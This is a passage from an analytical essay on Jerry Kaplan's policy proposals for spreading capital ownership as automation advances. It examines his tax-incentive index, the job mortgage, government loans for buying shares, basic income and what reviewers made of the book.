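- At least 80 percent of eligible employees, including all of the lowest-paid 80 percent, receive shares or options every year.
- The best-paid 1 percent of employees get no more than 15 percent of the total value.
- The lowest-paid 80 percent get at least half of the total value.
- Each award is worth at least $1,000 or 1 percent of cash pay, whichever is greater, although the required minimum never exceeds $2,500.

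Employees would own the shares outright within three years and would wait at most another year before they could sell them. They would not have to contribute anything or accept a lower salary, so people without savings could take part. McRitchie's rules are also much easier to check than a national index, because a company knows what it gives its own staff. But the rules cover only new awards, so a company could qualify even if its founder owned 60 percent of it.

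The incentive also looks weak. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, an extra dollar of deductible executive pay saves the company 21 cents. To qualify, the company must give the lowest-paid 80 percent of its employees at least $3.33 in shares for every dollar that goes to the best-paid 1 percent. The exemption would appeal mainly to companies that already wanted to give shares to most of their staff, much as the PBI would reward companies that already had many owners.

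### Whether tax breaks widen ownership

The best evidence that tax breaks can spread ownership comes from ESOPs. Freeman writes that tax advantages started their growth, and that their share of employment levelled off in the 1980s after Congress reduced those advantages. Yet by 2015, ESOPs and similar plans covered only about 13 percent of private-sector jobs. Freeman also warns that companies that adopt employee ownership for a tax break may gain less from it than those that adopt it for other reasons.

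Retirement accounts are a less encouraging precedent. Tax breaks have helped move a lot of stock into them, but the richest tenth of households still own most shares. A tax break can change the kind of account people keep their shares in without creating many new shareholders.

*New Technology Can Improve Life for Most Americans* (2026) calls for tax incentives to make companies share profits with employees, and argues that these incentives can be as strong as needed. This is true for small changes. But for a large transfer of ownership, even abolishing corporate tax completely may not be enough, as the sole owner's arithmetic shows, and the government would have to pay the owner or buy the shares itself.

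Taxes on shareholders may also affect ownership. *Taxation and the Evolution of Aggregate Corporate Ownership Concentration* traces American share ownership through the twentieth century, finds that it spread considerably after the Second World War, and argues that how steeply taxes rise with income can significantly influence who owns shares. If the rich pay a much higher rate on dividends than other people, shares are worth relatively less to them, so they have a reason to hold other assets. This method is probably less effective now that so much stock is in accounts that pay no tax on dividends. Kaplan's plan avoids that weakness because it changes the tax on the company, which affects the return on every share, including those in retirement accounts.

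## Kaplan's other proposals and how reviewers judged his program

The index would do little for people who have just lost their jobs, so Kaplan has a separate proposal for them, the job mortgage. He also wants the government to help citizens buy capital and to guarantee everyone a minimum income. He argues that economic growth can pay for sharing wealth more widely without taking from existing fortunes.

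### The job mortgage

Kaplan expects skills to go out of date faster than workers can replace them. In a passage from his book, which a forum user posted under the title *Interesting quote from interesting book*, he blames a system in which people first go to school and then get a job. That was fine, he writes, when people did more or less the same thing all their working lives. The job mortgage would let a worker pay for new training by borrowing against future earnings and nothing else:

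1. An employer gives the worker a nonbinding letter of intent to hire her if she learns certain skills.
2. A school designs its course around the skills that such employers want.
3. A private lender pays for the course, relying on the letter much as a home lender relies on an appraisal of the house.
4. The worker finishes the course and takes the job, or a better one elsewhere.
5. If the employer hires her, it gets a break on its payroll tax.
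6. She repays the loan from her wages, up to a fixed share of her income. If she is out of work, payments stop for a "reasonable" period.

Suppose the course costs $12,000 and the cap is 10 percent of income. A worker who earns $45,000 afterwards pays $4,500 a year and clears the debt, ignoring interest, in under three years. If she earns $25,000, she pays $2,500 a year and takes nearly five years.

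Accounts differ on who bears the loss if the worker does not get a job. In Brookings' *Humanizing an inhuman future*, the economist Kemal Derviş writes that the worker would repay only a fraction of the loan and the company would absorb the rest. But in the passage from the book, an employer that does not hire the worker only misses out on the tax break. Kaplan also compares the arrangement to a home loan, where he says the lender can take the house but nothing else, which suggests that the lender would bear the loss.

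The difference matters because an employer that risks nothing can hand out letters freely. With three openings, it could give letters to ten people, let lenders pay for their training and hire the best three. If it had to cover part of the unpaid loans, it would probably write fewer letters, and lenders could trust them more.

Kaplan told the Carnegie Council that the idea goes back to the economist Milton Friedman and others. In a 1955 essay, Friedman suggested that investors could pay for a person's training in return for a fraction of their later earnings. Friedman's investor would gain if the student became rich, like a shareholder in a successful company, whereas Kaplan's worker has a loan and can pay it off.

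Kaplan complains that the US government lends students money to study almost anything, whether or not employers want it. He thinks private lenders would sooner pay for nursing school than for a law degree. But federal loans mostly exclude the short courses that a displaced worker is likely to need. Holzer and Socolow (2026), in *Lessons Learned*, give the example of a three-month course in drawing blood, which probably does not qualify even if it reliably leads to a job. In July 2026, new federal grants began to cover some courses of eight to 15 weeks, but only at accredited institutions and for people on low incomes. The job mortgage could therefore fill a gap, but the gap comes from too little public money for short courses, not from the careless lending Kaplan complains about.

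### How similar loans have fared

Kaplan's job mortgage resembles two existing kinds of finance, income-share agreements and outcomes-based loans, and is closer to the loans. Under an income-share agreement, a student pays a percentage of income for a set period and has no fixed debt. An outcomes-based loan has a fixed balance, but the borrower makes payments only while earning more than a set amount.

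Purdue University ran a prominent income-share program called Back a Boiler. Pollack (2026), in *New Legislation Would Expand Student Access to Affordable Education Financing*, cites 2025 research finding that two-thirds of its students paid less than they would have on a comparable fixed-payment loan, and that low earners benefited most. Pollack works for Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that supports this kind of finance. Insight Into Academia's *The Promise and Peril of Income-Share Agreements* reports that some students and families complained that the terms were less clear and less affordable than they had expected, and that Purdue has since moved away from the agreements.

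Repayment has also been a problem in job training, the use Kaplan has in mind. In a 2025 evaluation of several programs, which Holzer and Socolow cite, the research organization MDRC found that participants valued the protection against paying for useless training, but that many struggled to repay and questioned whether the deal was worth it.

Holzer and Socolow reviewed the features of 33 American programs and found that repayment was stronger where employers, rather than trainees, paid the money back. Employers already know what they pay each worker, so nobody has to collect proof of income from trainees. But employers may recover the cost by offering lower wages. The evidence is mostly qualitative so far, and the paper comes from the research arm of Social Finance, a nonprofit that runs such a fund. Still, the evidence favors Derviş's version of the job mortgage, in which the employer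 has money at stake.

A training loan doesn't help if the training fails to raise pay. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, a review of public retraining in the United States, Jacobs concludes that government programs have historically not helped much. Kaplan's design responds to this problem because lenders will refuse to fund bad courses that they expect to lose money on. But lenders also have a reason to turn away risky students, who may need the training most. And if skills go out of date as fast as Kaplan predicts, employers may not know which ones they will need by the time a course ends.

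A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would address some of Kaplan's complaints about student debt. According to Senator Todd Young's summary of the bill, *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act*, it would limit payments to 20 percent of income and make the debt easier to clear in bankruptcy, which now requires student borrowers to prove "undue hardship." Anyone earning less than $39,900 a year, at 2026 levels, would owe no payments. Lenders could also base their terms on a course's graduation rate or its former students' earnings, which would steer money toward useful courses much as Kaplan wants.

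Even a successful job mortgage would not change who owns capital. The worker would earn a higher wage and pay part of it to investors until she had repaid them.

### Loans for buying capital

In his essay, Kaplan suggests cheap government loans, which would address ownership directly. The borrower could, "only slightly metaphorically", buy a robot to do her work for her.

His model is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers ownership of land after they had worked it for at least five years. Farmland made up most of the country's wealth in its early years, so giving away land spread ownership of that wealth. Kaplan puts land at only 6 percent of US assets now, or $14 trillion out of $225 trillion, and concludes that a modern version of the act should help people acquire financial assets.

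But a homesteader got the land without a debt. Suppose a citizen borrows $20,000 for 20 years at no interest and buys shares. If the shares rise 6 percent a year, she ends up with about $64,000, repays the loan and keeps $44,000. If the shares are down 30 percent when the loan falls due, she owes $6,000 more than they are worth. Kaplan's essay leaves open who would bear that loss. If the government did, borrowers would have a reason to buy the riskiest shares they could find.

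The government also had land to give, much of it taken from Native Americans, but it has no comparable stock of shares. Lending $20,000 to each of 250 million adults would take $5 trillion, and if the government paid 4 percent interest on that money, the subsidy would cost $200 billion a year. So much buying could also push up share prices, which would first benefit people who already owned shares.

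Under a tax and spending law of July 2025, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. These "Trump accounts" give citizens capital outright, so they avoid the main danger in Kaplan's loans, because a child whose shares fall owes nothing. They also spread the money over many companies, unlike his plan for Social Security.

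The government's payment is small, though. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that added the maximum of $5,000 every year would build up more than $140,000 at the same rate. The accounts will make nearly every child born in those four years a shareholder, but allowing other contributions could leave a wider gap between rich and poor children than the government's $1,000 alone would.

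### Basic income

Asked by an audience member at the Carnegie Council in January 2016 whether there should be a guaranteed minimum income, Kaplan said he was a "big proponent" of either a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, or a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings are low. For example, a negative income tax could guarantee $12,000 and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings would get $12,000, someone who earned $10,000 would get a $7,000 payment, and payments would end once earnings reached $24,000.

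Kaplan argued for this position from the Homestead Act too, saying that giving people assets to use productively is "not very far" from a basic income. He said study after study had shown that such payments free people to take risks and start businesses, but he named none. The comparison with homesteading is loose, because homesteaders had to work the land and ended up owning it, while a basic income requires no work and leaves recipients with an asset only if they can save some of it.

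It is unclear how central a universal basic income is to Kaplan's program. In the essay, he calls the idea of giving everyone money "rightfully odd, to say the least" and proposes loans instead. A 2015 commentary in Common Dreams reports that his book and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* both propose a universal basic income. But the reviews in *The Economist* and at Porchlight Books list only the job mortgage and the measures to spread ownership as the book's remedies.

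### Whether sharing new wealth leaves owners untouched

Kaplan relies on growth to make all this painless. An economy that doubles in 40 years grows about 1.75 percent a year. At that rate, he expects that by about 2055 the country will have created new assets worth as much as everything it owned when he wrote. He compares this to homestead land that expands by nearly 2 percent a year, so the government could keep giving it away without taking any from anyone.

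Kaplan applies his growth rate to GDP, but it fits output per person better. After inflation, US GDP roughly tripled between 1975 and 2015, while output per person roughly doubled. This error makes his estimate of total output too low, although the extra output also has to support more people.

The larger difficulty is that new wealth usually has an owner from the start. When a company grows, its shares rise in value, and the gain belongs to whoever holds them. Suppose a country has $100 trillion in wealth, of which the richest tenth own $70 trillion, and the total doubles in 40 years:

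| Wealth in trillions | Today | In 40 years, if nothing changes | In 40 years, if everyone shares the new wealth equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | $70 | $140 | $80 |
| Everyone else | $30 | $60 | $120 |

Kaplan is right that nobody has to become poorer than today. The richest tenth would still gain $10 trillion, while their share of the total would fall from 70 to 40 percent. But they would have $60 trillion less than without the policy, and they would surely regard it as a tax. It would also weaken their reason to invest, although Kaplan wants to share new wealth without interfering with its creation. Sharing only half of the growth would leave them with $110 trillion, or 55 percent of the total.

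Kaplan believes investors deserve most of the return on private investment, and much of the new wealth will be that kind of return, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

The middle column may understate what the richest would receive, because it assumes that ownership becomes no more concentrated. Eldar and Van Loo (2025) show in *Unequal Ownership* that the share of stock owned by the least wealthy 90 percent of US households fell by half over the past 20 years. If that trend continues, the case for Kaplan's program will be stronger, but existing owners will also have more to lose from it.

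Growth would also take years to pay for a basic income. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, 1.75 percent growth adds $525 billion in the first year, or $2,100 for each of 250 million adults. Even if the government took all the growth every year, leaving no room for wages or profits to rise, it would need more than five years to reach $12,000 a year per adult. The children's accounts would cost far less. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government would spend about $3.6 billion annually, roughly a thousandth of the yearly growth in wealth that Kaplan's figures imply.

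### What reviewers thought of the book

Most reviewers liked *Humans Need Not Apply*. *The Economist*, whose review the Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted in October 2015, praised its balance of stories and analysis and called Kaplan "unique in devising solutions." The review describes the job mortgage and the tax breaks for widely owned companies, but it does not assess their cost or whether they would work.

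In *Times Higher Education*, John Gilbey (2015), who teaches in the computer science department at Aberystwyth University, welcomed the book's breadth but sometimes wanted more detail. He found some examples "almost throwaway" and turned to the references. He saw it partly as a book by a Silicon Valley insider for Silicon Valley readers. His review does not discuss Kaplan's remedies, but his complaint about detail applies to them too, since accounts of the index give no formula and the job mortgage proposal leaves unclear how losses would be divided.

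Emma Jacobs of the *Financial Times* wrote that Kaplan prefers "pragmatic solutions to a shrinking pool of jobs" to the usual arguments between optimists and pessimists. Her line is among the publisher's blurbs on the Portobello Bookshop's page. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so it is weak evidence of her full opinion.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, found Kaplan's case about assets and labor persuasive and called his policy proposals "unique", according to NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers early copies of books. His comments were advance praise for the cover, and calling the proposals unique does not necessarily mean he thought they were good.

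### What reviewers thought of the proposals

Derviş, a former economy minister of Turkey, gave the proposals the most serious attention, in a January 2016 article in the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work*. He thought that the job mortgage and better legal protection for people who are partly self-employed would "undoubtedly be useful", but that neither matched the scale of the change. He warned that digital technology could affect about 20 percent of GDP and 40 percent of jobs in advanced countries by 2030.

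Derviş preferred portable benefits, which the advisory body France Stratégie and the American entrepreneur Nick Hanauer had proposed in similar forms. People would earn claims by living legally in a country, studying, working or doing community service, and could exchange them for family leave, retraining or extra retirement income. A worker could keep her claims when she changed jobs. Portable benefits would give her more security than a single training loan, but like the job mortgage they would not make her an owner of capital.

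Derviş also prefers stronger competition policy, which addresses Kaplan's diagnosis more directly. He cites the book's example of Amazon, which became so large that smaller companies could not match its fast, free delivery. If governments prevented such dominance, customers would get more of the gains through lower prices, and there would be less monopoly profit to share out. Kaplan's index would leave the profit in place and try to spread it among more owners, but a government could adopt both policies.

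Derviş does not mention the index. Porchlight Books describes it approvingly as a way to broaden ownership but does not test it, and *The Economist* mentions the tax break without judging it. The good reviews therefore endorse the book but hardly evaluate the index. A brief web search found no economist, tax scholar or lawmaker who had taken up the index, though a longer one might.

The proposal most similar to Kaplan's index is a public index of employee ownership, proposed by William Mundell, the founder of an organization called Work to Own. Mundell describes it as a "company Gini coefficient" that would measure how employees' shares are spread within and between companies. It relies on publicity rather than tax, which Kaplan uses, because companies would want a good score for their reputation and perhaps their share price. That would cost the government far less than a tax cut, but the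 score would count only employees, so a highly automated company could score well with very few owners.
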